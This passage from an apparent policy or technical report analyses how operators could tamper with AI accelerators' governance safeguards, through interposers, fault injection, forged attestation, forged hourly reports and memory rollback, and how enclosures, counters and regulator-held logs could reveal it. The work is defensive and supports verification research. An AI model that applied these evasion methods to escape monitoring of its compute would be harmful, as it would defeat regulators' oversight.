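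They also showed how this could affect AI chips. Confidential computing on an NVIDIA GPU relies partly on the server processor beside it. With a forged statement from that processor, the researchers could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while running their workload without any of the protection. They didn't have to open the GPU or attach anything to it, so an inspector who examined only the GPUs would find no sign of the attack, however good their instruments.

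AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for this attack because physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to stop. Intel (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the memory encryption on existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

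So far they have been right. The Hacker News (2026) describes another interposer, DDRop, which costs under $200 to build and works against current protections from both companies. Those protections don't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't verify that it is reading the latest version of its data.

Chuang and colleagues say that users have responded by checking where a server is, and they suggest accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places. This helps a customer who trusts the data centre, but not a regulator who is worried about the company that runs it.

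### What the preparation leaves behind

An attack can leave the chip unmarked while the surrounding equipment shows signs of tampering. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) calls its electromagnetic attack on small NVIDIA boards non-invasive, although it required removing the heatsink. The attack's effects lasted no longer than the next reset. An operator who did something similar would have to reattach the heatsink with fresh thermal paste, which carries heat from the chip. An inspector might notice that this paste looks newer than the paste on neighbouring chips.

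Solder is harder to restore to its original state. Someone who removes a wire or replaces a component may leave residue, a joint with a different shape, or slight heat damage to the board. A careful technician can reduce these signs, but has to do so on every chip.

The memory that stores the firmware may hold another trace. *Semi-invasive attacks* (Skorobogatov, 2005) showed that it was feasible to recover information from erased flash memory, which typically holds firmware. A laboratory might find remnants of altered firmware even after the operator has restored the original. Those experiments are over twenty years old, and newer memory may behave differently. The operator could also remove this trace by replacing the whole memory chip, although that would mean more soldering.

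Ordinary maintenance causes many of these signs, so none of them proves tampering. Technicians replace memory modules and reseat heatsinks, and repair workshops rework boards. If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre have had a legitimate repair, an inspector who samples 300 will find about 15 with suspicious marks, even if the operator is honest. The marks are useful only if the inspector can compare them with a repair history that the operator couldn't have invented afterwards. Without one, the inspector may have little chance of recognising a tampered chip, even when the trace is plainly visible.

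The operator also has to choose between restoring the chips quickly and restoring them thoroughly. If it leaves the wires in place between visits and hides only the control board, it can resume within hours, but an inspector who looks closely will find the wires. Removing everything and cleaning the boards leaves less to find but takes far more time per chip. Interposers largely avoid this tradeoff because they come out without soldering, and software attacks avoid it completely.

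### From one server to thousands of chips

Most published attacks involve a few devices on a laboratory bench. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI computing as using thousands of AI chips for several months. An attack that works on one phone or security key may or may not be practical at that scale, depending on the labour per chip, how often the attack fails, and whether the effect survives a restart.

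Labour is a real obstacle to soldering. Suppose an operator wants to misuse 2,000 accelerators, as in the earlier example, and each takes four hours to prepare, as the AMD server did. The work would take 8,000 hours, or 50 days for a crew of 20 working eight hours a day. If restoring each chip takes two hours, that adds 25 days. With inspections every 90 days, all the chips could run together for only 15 days in each interval.

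These figures probably overstate how long the operator would need. Part of the four hours went on finding the right timing for the processor, and a crew might reuse much of that work on identical chips. A hundred technicians would need 15 days for both jobs instead of 75, leaving 75 days for illicit compute.

A high failure rate matters less because an operator can automate the attempts and run them on all the chips at once. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which used voltage glitches on a small microcontroller, calls the technique "inherently probabilistic" and imprecise. If the average wait is 46.5 minutes and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the slowest of 2,000 chips takes about eight times the average, or a little over six hours. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that their successes were not evenly spread over time, so the slowest chips could take longer. Even a delay of several days would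 matter little in a 90-day interval between inspections.

*BarkBeetle* suggests that electromagnetic pulses or lasers would be more precise. But lasers usually require an open package, so an operator who used them to gain reliability would leave a trace that is harder to hide.

Restarts matter more, because they generally erase the effects of a fault. The AMD attack has to succeed again every time the machine starts. Suppose each of the 2,000 chips restarts once every 100 days because of crashes or maintenance. The operator would have to repeat the attack on 20 chips a day, taking an average of 46.5 minutes each time. On average, fewer than one chip would be out of use at any moment, so a few spares would be enough.

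But the equipment has to stay attached for as long as the illicit computation runs, so an inspector who arrived without warning could find thousands of wired boards. Stealing a key, by contrast, has to succeed only once, even if that takes days of failed attempts.

Chip designers could make the failure rate matter much more by scattering thousands of small security circuits across an accelerator, as Petrie (2025) proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Each circuit would block a small but essential part of the chip's work unless it found a valid licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area.

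If glitching each circuit took 500 attempts at three seconds each, an attacker would need about 25 minutes per circuit, or 174 days to work through all 10,000 one by one. But the attacker would never finish, because each circuit's allowance resets to zero when the chip powers on. If failed attempts forced a restart, as they did with the AMD processor, each failure would undo the earlier successes. The attacker would have to defeat thousands of circuits at the same time, and Petrie would randomise the timing of the circuits' checks to prevent this.

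The design would also make permanent changes harder. The features of advanced AI chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve, and the attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip without breaking it. But Petrie's design is only a proposal, and the failure rate in this calculation comes from a very different circuit. Designers could also add detectors that react to sudden voltage changes. Buhren and Krachenfels consider an NVIDIA patent for such a detector promising but caution that some glitches might cause errors without triggering it.

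Recent work on GPUs shows that generalising from one device to another is risky. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits change value. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight such changes on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. It reports none on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop GPU with the same type of memory as the A6000.

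A year later, *GPUThor* (2026) reported between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit changes as earlier GPU attacks. The attack also overcame error correction, which is meant to repair such changes, and could give an attacker control that an ordinary program shouldn't have. All four GPU models the paper lists are workstation cards, so it doesn't contradict the earlier A100 result. But it took only about a year for this stronger attack to follow one that had looked too weak to be of much practical use.

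None of these experiments disabled a safeguard on a data-centre accelerator, restored the chip and then gave it to an inspector. The lack of such a test is only weak evidence that governed chips would resist tampering, because researchers have not had such chips to attack. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around safeguards on AI chips until research on securing them makes substantial progress. O'Gara and colleagues likewise list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

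The evidence for attacks that leave no physical trace is strongest for stealing keys from a few machines, which researchers have done repeatedly and cheaply on servers. It is weaker for inducing physical faults in thousands of chips at once, because the labour and attached equipment would help an inspector detect the tampering. Software attacks can also reach thousands of chips, and would leave the fewest physical traces.

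### Attack classes and their likely traces

The last two columns of the table are mostly inferred from the access each attack needs, because the published experiments mainly tested whether the attack worked and provide little information about how the hardware looked afterwards.

| Attack class | What the operator has to open or attach | Can the operator reverse it? | Likely physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
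| Faults caused by software | Nothing | Usually, by restarting the chip and reloading its data | None |
| Side-channel measurement | Often the server case, sometimes the heatsink | The chip doesn't change, but a stolen key stays stolen | None on the chip; perhaps a disturbed heatsink or marks from a sensor |
| Memory interposer | The server case | Yes, by taking the interposer out | Visible while installed; afterwards perhaps wear on the memory socket |
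| Voltage or clock fault | The server case, often with wires soldered to the board | The fault disappears, but the solder is hard to restore perfectly | Reworked solder or residue on the board |
| Electromagnetic fault | The server case and usually the heatsink | Yes, apart from the heatsink's original fitting | Fresh thermal paste or marks on the heatsink |
| Laser or other optical attack (semi-invasive) | The chip's package, unless the silicon is already exposed | The fault disappears, but the package stays open | An opened or repaired package |
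| Probing or circuit editing (invasive) | The package and the passivation layer | Practically never | Permanent damage, or a chip missing from the inventory |

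## Which physical barriers record an intrusion for good?

Many of the attacks in the previous section leave the chip unmarked but require the operator to open the server. A barrier around the hardware can record that intrusion if opening the barrier makes a change that the operator can't undo before the next inspection. The barrier also has to enclose the parts being attacked. An enclosure around the GPU alone would not have recorded the attack by Chuang and colleagues on the server processor beside it. No physical barrier records an attack that works purely through software.

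### A mesh that erases keys

First-generation protective enclosures surround the circuit board with a mesh of fine conducting tracks. A monitoring circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures an electrical property of the mesh, such as its resistance. If someone cuts a track, the reading leaves its permitted range, and the circuit erases the secret keys. A battery keeps the circuit running when the device has no other power.

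*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) explains that FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, has four levels, and that devices at level three and above should detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, certified at level four, uses a mesh together with voltage and temperature sensors.

The lasting trace of the intrusion is the loss of the key. An operator with enough skill could repair the broken track or replace the mesh, but that wouldn't restore the key. When the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip can't sign it with the key in the registry. The inspector can notice this without a microscope, so the chance of recognising a tampered chip is close to one, provided the alarm worked and the operator has no copy of the key.

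The battery is a weak point. Staat and colleagues say that a device with a battery-powered monitoring circuit must treat even a brief loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the circuit while the power was off. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests supplying power during shipment, fitting batteries, or designing the chip so that a loss of power disables it permanently. The last option stops an operator from defeating the monitoring by waiting for the battery to run down, but a faulty battery would then permanently disable an expensive accelerator.

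False alarms also give the operator an excuse for erased keys. At the earlier rate of one per chip every ten years, false alarms would erase about 250 keys in a 90-day interval at a site with 10,000 chips. An operator who had tampered with five chips could report them as false alarms too. The regulator would have to collect and examine the failed chips before issuing new keys, instead of relying on the operator's word.

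Attackers have also bypassed tamper sensors without triggering them, which leaves the key intact and no cryptographic trace. Staat and colleagues mention researchers who used needles to defeat the protection in two models of card-payment terminal, and others who reached a chip's circuits from the back, where its sensors didn't detect them. But Staat and colleagues knew of no public account of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art hardware security module.

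In *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees for AI, Petrie and Aarne (2025) likewise found no public break of the four devices then certified at level four, although someone had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Manufacturers keep these designs secret and have little reason to publicise failures, so the lack of public breaks is only modest evidence of strength. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

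### An enclosure that makes its own key

Some newer enclosures need no battery because they calculate the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead of storing it. A PUF is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variation serves as a fingerprint. If someone damages the enclosure, the fingerprint changes and the device can no longer calculate the key.

Immler and colleagues developed the best-documented example in 2018 and 2019. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. One version is a foil of 18.5 by 9 centimetres that wraps around a circuit board, and another covers only the top or bottom. The foil contains two layers of 16 copper electrodes, each a tenth of a millimetre wide. Where electrodes from the two layers cross, they can store a tiny amount of charge, and their capacity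 to do so (capacitance) varies slightly from one crossing to the next. The device compares pairs of crossings to obtain 128 values.

1. **Enrolment.** The manufacturer measures the 128 values and has the device choose a random key. The device stores helper data, which links the key to the values, but not the key itself.
2. **Start-up.** The device measures the values again and combines them with the helper data to recover the key.
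3. **Check.** The device uses the key to unlock its other secrets. If this fails, it raises an alarm and erases them.

A drill 0.3 millimetres wide cuts at least one electrode in each layer. According to Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, this destroys 23 of the 128 values.

This arrangement suits occasional inspections better than a mesh does, because the damage stays in the copper whether or not the device has power. If an operator drills through the foil on day 40 with the machine switched off, the foil will still give the wrong values on day 90. It is less suited to stopping an attack in progress. Petrie and Aarne note that calculating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within about a millisecond, so a device that someone might attack while it is running needs active sensors as well. Immler and colleagues'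 enclosure includes faster sensing for use while the device is running.

Losing the key also may not stop the chip from computing. A designer could use the key to encrypt firmware that the chip needs to run. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its chips, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. If the safeguard only reports, the operator may be able to keep computing until the inspector asks for a signature.

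### How much change counts as tampering?

No fingerprint gives exactly the same reading twice. Suppose the manufacturer enrols a value *x* and a later reading is

*y* = *x* + *v* + *b*,

where *v* is harmless variation from noise, heat and ageing, and *b* is the change caused by an intrusion. The device calculates a distance *D* between the new readings and the enrolled ones, and raises an alarm if *D* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The false-alarm rate is the chance that *D* > *τ* when nobody has touched the device. The missed-detection rate is the chance that *D* ≤ *τ* when somebody has. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed intrusions.

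When a fingerprint produces a key, *D* is in effect the number of wrong values, and *τ* is the number of wrong values the device can correct. Garb and colleagues, for example, report values ranging from −10,000 to 10,000 in the units of the measuring circuit. Noise had a standard deviation of 129 units over 200 consecutive readings of the same cover. Earlier designs divided the range into 40 intervals of 500 units and used helper data to shift every enrolled value to the centre of its interval.

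A value is then wrong if noise moves it by more than 250 units, or 1.94 standard deviations, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. (Garb and colleagues say that 99.99 per cent of readings stay in the interval, but that would require 500 units on each side of the centre.) On average, nearly seven of the 128 values are wrong. All 128 are right only about once in 1,000 start-ups, so without correction an honest operator's chip would almost never start.

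Designers therefore use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a reading with a few wrong values still gives the right key. Suppose the code can correct up to 21 wrong values. An untouched device then fails about once in a million start-ups. The table shows what happens to damaged covers, assuming every damaged value is read wrongly and only noise affects the others.

| Condition of the cover | Average number of wrong values | Code corrects up to | Chance that the key survives a start-up |
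|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 7 | 21 | 99.9999% |
| Small hole, 10 values damaged | 16 | 21 | 98% |
| Drill hole, 23 values damaged | 29 | 21 | 0 |
| Drill hole, 23 values damaged | 29 | 30 | 81% |

The code that makes the chip reliable also hides the small hole. The damage remains, so the key has a 2 per cent chance of failing at every restart. But if the chip restarts once every 100 days, as in the earlier example, the first failure would come after about 12 years on average.

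Heat makes the choice harder. Garb and colleagues found that most values moved by up to 700 units between 20°C and 60°C, and some by as much as 1,500. An interval allows only 250. A designer who wanted the cover to work when hot might raise the tolerance from 21 wrong values to 30, but the code would then hide about four in five of the larger drill holes. Ageing is another reason to raise the tolerance, because the chip must still work after several years.

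### Correcting heat without correcting damage

Heat changes many readings by a moderate amount, whereas drilling badly disrupts the readings that depend on the severed electrodes. An error-correcting code can make some use of this difference. One approach, which Garb and colleagues attribute to Immler and a co-author, corrects a reading only if it has moved to a neighbouring interval. Larger jumps remain uncorrected, so the key is lost.

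Garb and colleagues used a wiretap code, which assumes that an eavesdropper receives a noisier version of a message than the intended recipient does. Here, the intended recipient is the device with an intact cover, and the eavesdropper is an attacker who has drilled through the cover. The code puts random filler in the positions that the attacker could still read and the key in the positions that only a device with an intact cover can recover reliably.

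A simulation was based on measurements of real covers. With eight intervals instead of 40, the cover produced a 306-bit secret, and an attacker with a drilled cover would still need an estimated 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. At 20°C, the device failed to recover its secret one to four times per million attempts, depending on the decoding method. The design works between 5°C and 35°C.

Greater reliability again reduced security. If the designers accepted an error rate of up to 5 per cent for each part of the secret, the attacker would need about 2¹⁶³ guesses. The design with 2¹⁰⁰ required an error rate of no more than one in a million. Garb and colleagues limited their claim to holes of 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres. Lasers can make holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, and error correction can't protect against those. A thicker casing helps because a deeper hole has to be wider, and a probe has to fit through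 it.

Maringer and Hiller give reasons to doubt that 128 values are enough. They assume that the attacker knows which 18 per cent of the values the drill has destroyed and reads the rest as accurately as the device does. Under those conditions, a foil with eight intervals needs at least 459 values for 128-bit security, a common target in cryptography. They show that about 1,400 values would be enough with four intervals, so the true minimum lies between the two figures.

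The estimate of 2¹⁰⁰ guesses also seems too high. Each value falls into one of eight intervals, so it contributes at most three bits, and 23 missing values contribute at most 69. An attacker who had the surviving values and the helper data would therefore need no more than about 2⁶⁹ guesses. That is still a very large number, but an operator with thousands of AI accelerators is better equipped to make guesses than most attackers are. More electrodes would solve the problem in principle but would make the foil more complicated.

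### Random particles in a coating

A PUF can also sit directly on the silicon. Garb and colleagues credit Tuyls and colleagues (2006) with a coating that contains randomly arranged particles. The manufacturer spreads it over the chip, and sensors underneath measure its capacitance, which depends on where the particles lie. The chip can derive a key from these readings much as it would with a foil. Someone who cuts through the coating removes or moves particles and can't realistically put them all back where they were.

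The coating needs no battery, and it protects the chip even if the operator has already opened the server. But it covers only a small area, so it would record an attempt to probe the circuits beneath it but not an interposer between the processor and its memory, or a wire soldered to the circuit board. A coating on one face of the chip might also miss an attack from the other face, just as the sensors missed the attacks from the back of a chip.

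Cooling limits where a coating can go. Petrie and Aarne say that any barrier between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat very well. A coating there would also have to keep its electrical properties stable through years of heating and cooling.

### Radio waves in a closed cabinet

Staat and colleagues tested a way to protect a whole server without wrapping it in foil. One antenna inside a metal case sends radio waves, which reflect off the walls and components before reaching a second antenna. The strength of the received signal at each frequency forms a fingerprint of everything inside. Pushing a needle into the case changes the reflections.

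Their distance formula compares the enrolled signal strength *Aₖ* with the new strength *Bₖ* at each frequency *k*:

*dₖ* = 1 − 2*AₖBₖ*/(*Aₖ*² + *Bₖ*²).

The result is zero if the two are equal and approaches one as they diverge. If the signal at one frequency doubles, *dₖ* is 0.2, but if it grows by 10 per cent, *dₖ* is only about 0.005. The overall distance *D* is the average of *dₖ* over all frequencies, and this experiment used 500 between 2 and 9 gigahertz. Doubling the signal at 5 per cent of the frequencies and leaving the rest unchanged gives a *D* of 0.01.

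A robot lowered needles through holes the researchers had drilled in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres wide once it was 16 millimetres deep. A harder test ran for ten days on a Dell server whose processor switched between idle and full load. The researchers recorded 300 readings beforehand and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, laboratory equipment detected a needle one millimetre wide at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 of them.

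These results cover only the part of the server that the radio waves reached well. The lid had 170 usable holes, and the researchers left most of the other 53 out of the long test because they lay in a region that the antennas covered poorly. Areas close to the walls are also hard to monitor, which could leave the underside of the main circuit board exposed. More antennas would improve coverage under the lid, but monitoring the areas near the walls might require a different server design. The researchers also suggest testing needles made mostly of plastic, which might disturb the radio waves less than metal does.

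A radio fingerprint can return to normal, which is the larger limitation for an inspector who arrives weeks later. The holes in the lid had a negligible effect on the readings, so once the robot withdrew the needle, the radio signal would show little sign of the intrusion. The system leaves a lasting trace only if it is running during the intrusion and erases a key when it detects it, so it needs a battery, as the mesh does. An inspector might see a hole in the lid, but a careful operator could fit a new one.

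Fans also make detection harder because they move constantly. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues measured their effect in a desktop computer with 250 needle positions (*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, 2025). They used a much narrower band of frequencies, which regulators would be more likely to permit. With the fan off, the system missed 24 per cent of the needles and gave no false alarms. Turning the fan on without changing the threshold produced false alarms in 83 per cent of the readings. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms but made the system miss 77 per cent of the needles.

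The researchers then adjusted a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case to reduce the fan's influence on the signal. With the fan running, the system missed 23 per cent of the needles and gave no false alarms, about the same as with the fan off. This was an improvement, but a regulator would want a single reading to be far more reliable. An AI server with several powerful fans would also be a harder test than a desktop computer with one.

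The panel also helps against an operator who studies the fingerprint. Staat and colleagues had assumed that nobody could predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues consider an attacker who builds a replica of the server, measures the change and transmits a signal that cancels it. This worked in their experiments when the attacker knew how the reflectors were set. When the settings were random and secret, and the band was wide enough, the system missed fewer than 10 per cent of the needles.

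Random settings could also let an inspector check a cabinet remotely, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues point to proposals by Rührmair, Tobisch and their colleagues for this kind of check. The inspector would record an untouched cabinet's responses to many different settings, later ask for the responses to a few of them, and compare the answers. The check works only if the operator can't predict the responses. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave establishing whether their system meets that condition to future work.

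### Cooling and repair

Enclosures have mostly protected devices that produce little heat, but Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for a single NVIDIA B200, about as much as a small electric heater. If the enclosure surrounds both the chip and its cooler, air or liquid has to get in and out without also letting in a probe. They propose passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path and whose shape the radio system monitors. Another proposal, for liquid cooling, is a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a separate loop outside. The sensing parts would also have to stay within their temperature range, which has an upper limit of 35°C in Garb and colleagues' design.

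Some connections must always pass through the barrier. Garb and colleagues note that the power supply remains accessible from outside their foil. They rely mainly on circuits that monitor the supply, because a voltage attack would not damage the foil.

Repairs may be the more persistent difficulty. Every authorised opening resembles an intrusion, and a mesh can't be resealed once opened. The problem grows with the size of the enclosure. If each accelerator had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, there would be a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure in an enclosed rack of 72. Smaller enclosures avoid exposing 71 working accelerators to replace one, but Petrie and Aarne expect them to take longer to design because they must fit closely around particular hardware.

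Another suggestion is to install spare accelerators in each enclosure and leave failed ones in place, which removes a regular excuse for opening the enclosure. This requires the operator to supply extra hardware. It works better when the accelerators connect through central switches than when they connect in a grid, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

### Can the operator fit a new cover?

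An operator who can't repair a damaged cover may be able to replace it. The trace is then permanent only if the replacement fails inspection. Random manufacturing variation helps inspectors detect a new foil or coating, because its fingerprint will differ from the original's, whereas meshes of the same model are meant to be interchangeable. The table compares what would remain after a successful physical restoration.

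| Barrier | Does it register an intrusion with the power off? | What remains after restoration | How the operator might avoid a lasting trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Only on battery power | A missing key | Bypass the mesh, or use a copy of the key |
| Capacitive enclosure | Yes, at the next start-up | A missing key, and a new fingerprint if the operator replaced the cover | Make a hole smaller than the tolerance, or enrol a new cover |
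| Particle coating | Yes, at the next start-up | A missing key and a damaged or different coating | Attack a part that the coating doesn't cover |
| Radio fingerprint | Only on battery power | A missing key, but perhaps a normal radio reading | Use a blind spot, or enrol a new reference reading |

Features that make maintenance easier can weaken the record of an intrusion. Staat and colleagues consider it an advantage that technicians can open a radio-protected case and then record a new reference. Garb and colleagues' design also allows a second enrolment, for example after transport. An operator that can start an enrolment can open the case, tamper with the chip, fit a new cover and enrol that cover as genuine. The device should therefore accept a new enrolment only with the regulator's signature, and the registry should record when and why each one took place.

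The device in Garb and colleagues' design chooses its key at random and then uses helper data to link the key to the cover. The mathematics doesn't tie a key to one cover, so someone who had stolen the key could in principle link it to a replacement cover. The new cover would have the wrong fingerprint, but the chip would still sign the inspector's random number correctly. The inspector could detect the replacement only by comparing the cover's own readings with those from the original enrolment, or by requiring helper data that the manufacturer had signed for that particular cover.

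"Unclonable" means that nobody can deliberately manufacture a second cover with the same random variations. The term's main limit is that an attacker may still be able to copy the readings or the key. The key passes through wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might read it there with fine probes or lasers. Maringer and Hiller identify a similar weak point between the measuring circuit and the key calculation, where tapping a single wire could reveal one complete set of surviving values before the device reacts.

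The best defence is to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying enough of the fingerprint. If that works, and the regulator controls enrolment, an operator who breaks in can use the chip for illicit compute only until its next inspection.

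## Can the chip's own records reveal a period of tampering?

Physical barriers can show that someone broke through them, but they don't reveal attacks through software. A chip can also keep records of its activity, such as how often it started, which firmware it ran and how much work it did. These records help an inspector on day 90 only if the operator couldn't rewrite them while restoring the chip.

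The safeguard usually writes the records, so it writes nothing while disabled. The evidence of tampering is then a missing entry, which an inspector can notice only if they know how many entries to expect.

### Records kept on the chip

The simplest record is a monotonic counter, which *CRISP* (2024) defines as one that a device can increase but never decrease or reset. If the counter goes up once an hour while the safeguard is running, it should rise by 2,160 between inspections 90 days apart. If the operator disables the safeguard for 80 of those days, the counter rises by only 240.

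A counter of start-ups would expose some attacks because it would show more starts than expected. The voltage attack on AMD's server processors, for example, usually took hundreds of restarts to succeed. A governed chip under a similar attack would count those restarts, as long as it raised the counter before the attack took effect. To hide the extra starts, the operator would have to alter or replace the memory that stores the counter.

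Few products include a good counter. Commercial secure environments rarely offer any counter, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026). *CRISP* describes the counters on some Intel processors and in the small security chips called Trusted Platform Modules as slow and short-lived. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) cites measurements of 4 to 17 increases a second for Intel's counters. That is too slow to log every small task but fast enough for an hourly entry, which needs about 44,000 increases in five years.

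One-time fuses are harder to reverse. Petrie and Aarne describe the antifuse, which starts as a break in a circuit and becomes a permanent connection when the chip applies a high voltage. Petrie suggests using up one antifuse for each licence, so that 2,000 would cover five years of daily licences. An operator can't restore a used antifuse but may be able to stop the chip from using up a new one. Petrie notes that the high voltage comes from a source outside the protected circuit, which an attacker might disable. A designer could make the chip check that the antifuse has changed before it continues.

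A hash-chained log can hold more detail. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changes or removes an entry, the next one no longer matches. If the chip has a reliable clock, a bypass leaves a gap in the log's timestamps. However, an operator can delete the newest entries without breaking the chain, and someone with the signing key can rebuild the whole chain.

Measured boot records which software the chip started. Each stage takes a fingerprint of the next stage before running it and adds it to a running total, which only a restart clears. The total reveals altered firmware while that firmware is in place. Once the operator restores the original firmware and restarts the chip, the total returns to normal, so the inspector needs a permanent log of totals from earlier starts. Even such a log could have missed the attack on AMD's processors, which left the attestation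 reports valid.

### A gap of 1,920 reports

All these records stay in the operator's building for the 90 days, while signed reports to a regulator leave it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send frequent signals that all is well, and that someone investigate any accelerator that fails to send one.

If each chip reports hourly and inspections are 90 days apart, the regulator expects 90 × 24 = 2,160 reports per chip between inspections. If the operator stops the safeguard from reporting for 80 days, 80 × 24 = 1,920 of those reports will be missing. Restoring the chip doesn't replace the missing reports, because the regulator holds the list of reports.

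The regulator also learns about the problem long before day 90. Suppose 1 per cent of hourly reports go missing for ordinary reasons, so that an untampered chip misses about 22 in 90 days. If the losses are independent, the chance that any given six consecutive reports all go missing is one in a trillion, so the regulator could start inquiring after six hours. If an inspector arrived five days later, the operator in the earlier example would have had roughly five days on its 2,000 chips instead of 80 days.

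Real report losses are not independent, since a network fault can block every report from a building for a day. The chips could store their reports and send them when the connection returns, but an operator could exploit this by restoring the chips and then making them produce a batch of backdated reports. To prevent this, the regulator can publish a new random number every hour for the chips to include. A chip must have written its report after the number was published and before the report arrived. If the report arrives weeks late, the chip could have written it after being restored, so the regulator has to treat reports delayed by a long network failure as missing.

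An operator may also say that the chips that stopped reporting were broken or switched off. If 1 per cent of a site's 10,000 chips are normally out of service, the operator could misuse 100 without attracting attention, but so few chips would take years to train a large model. The operator would find it much harder to explain missing reports from 2,000 chips. The inspector still needs a way to check the explanation, because a missing report doesn't show that the chip was computing.

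### How an operator could fill the gap

An operator with a copy of the signing key can send the 1,920 missing reports from any computer, so the regulator receives all 2,160 on time, each with a valid signature. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their location, and the same applies to chips that report their use.

The chip's own records may then be the only evidence that contradicts the forged reports. Suppose the chip numbers its reports with a monotonic counter and had sent 120 before the operator disabled the safeguard. After restoration, its next report is number 121, but the regulator expects number 2,041 because the other computer sent 1,920 forged reports in the meantime. The operator could close the gap by making the chip quickly produce 1,920 reports and discarding them, unless the counter can rise only once an hour. If the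 reports form a hash chain, the chip's chain also has to match the forged one. The operator could also keep sending forged reports from the other computer and block the chip's own reports from reaching the regulator. An inspector could expose this by connecting directly to the chip and requesting its latest report.

The operator can also leave the key alone and have the computing part do illicit work that the security processor doesn't monitor. The security processor keeps signing accurate reports about everything it does monitor, so the counters, the chain and the signatures are all correct.

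Petrie and Aarne consider this risk higher for monitors that are not on the main data path, because an operator may be able to feed them false readings. They propose an "interlock", a monitor on the only route by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. A monitor on the network connection covers the traffic between servers, but it would miss a job that stays inside one server unless it also reads the accelerators' memory. Petrie raises a similar problem for chips with many small security circuits, where an operator might find a route for computation that none of the circuits controls. He recommends auditing the chip's layout for such routes.

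An independent power meter can expose the crudest false reports, which claim that busy chips are idle. At 1,200 watts each, 2,000 busy chips draw 2.4 megawatts, which is hard to reconcile with such a claim. But the meter can't expose a false report that describes a permitted job needing the same amount of power.

### Writing back an old copy

If the chip keeps its usage total in a separate memory chip, an operator can falsify the total without disabling the meter. The operator copies that memory, lets the meter run, and writes the old copy back before the inspection.

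Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, demonstrated this kind of rollback on an iPhone 5c, six months after the director of the FBI said publicly that the method didn't work. The phone limited passcode attempts and stored the count of wrong guesses in its memory chip. When Skorobogatov restored an earlier copy of the memory, the phone allowed more guesses. He estimated that he could try every four-digit passcode this way in about 40 hours, using parts that cost less than $100.

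Encryption didn't prevent the rollback. Skorobogatov never extracted the secret key in the phone's main chip, and he didn't need it because the old copy was genuine. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* makes the same point about sealed data, which a secure environment encrypts so that only it can read them. The seal doesn't show whether the data are the latest version. A hash chain doesn't help either, since an old copy of a valid chain is also valid.

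Each rollback causes some wear, because flash memory survives a limited number of rewrites. Skorobogatov puts that limit at a few thousand, and trying every four-digit passcode could take 1,667 rewrites. An operator who rolls back a governed chip before each inspection needs only about four rewrites a year. Skorobogatov also made a working duplicate of the memory chip, which avoided wearing the original.

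One defence is to tie the stored records to a monotonic counter kept somewhere else. Several research systems described in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) do this by reducing all their records to one fingerprint, combining it with the counter's current value, and signing the result. When a system loads the records again, it compares the stored value with the counter. If the counter rises every hour and the operator restores an 80-day-old copy, the stored value will be 1,920 steps behind.

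An honest operator's records can also fall behind the counter. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that a device can't distinguish a rollback from a server crash. If the server crashes after the counter rises but before the device saves its records, the records end up one step behind. The regulator can tolerate an occasional one-step gap but should count these gaps, because an operator could otherwise roll back the records one hour at a time.

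The counter is still part of the operator's hardware, and *Trust Management as a Service* notes that the protection fails if an attacker can also roll back the counter. To avoid this, the chip can send the regulator a fingerprint of its latest records, which commits the operator to their contents without revealing them. If the operator later presents an old copy, its fingerprint won't match the latest one the regulator holds. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so hourly fingerprints from 10,000 chips over 90 days take up only about 0.7 gigabytes.

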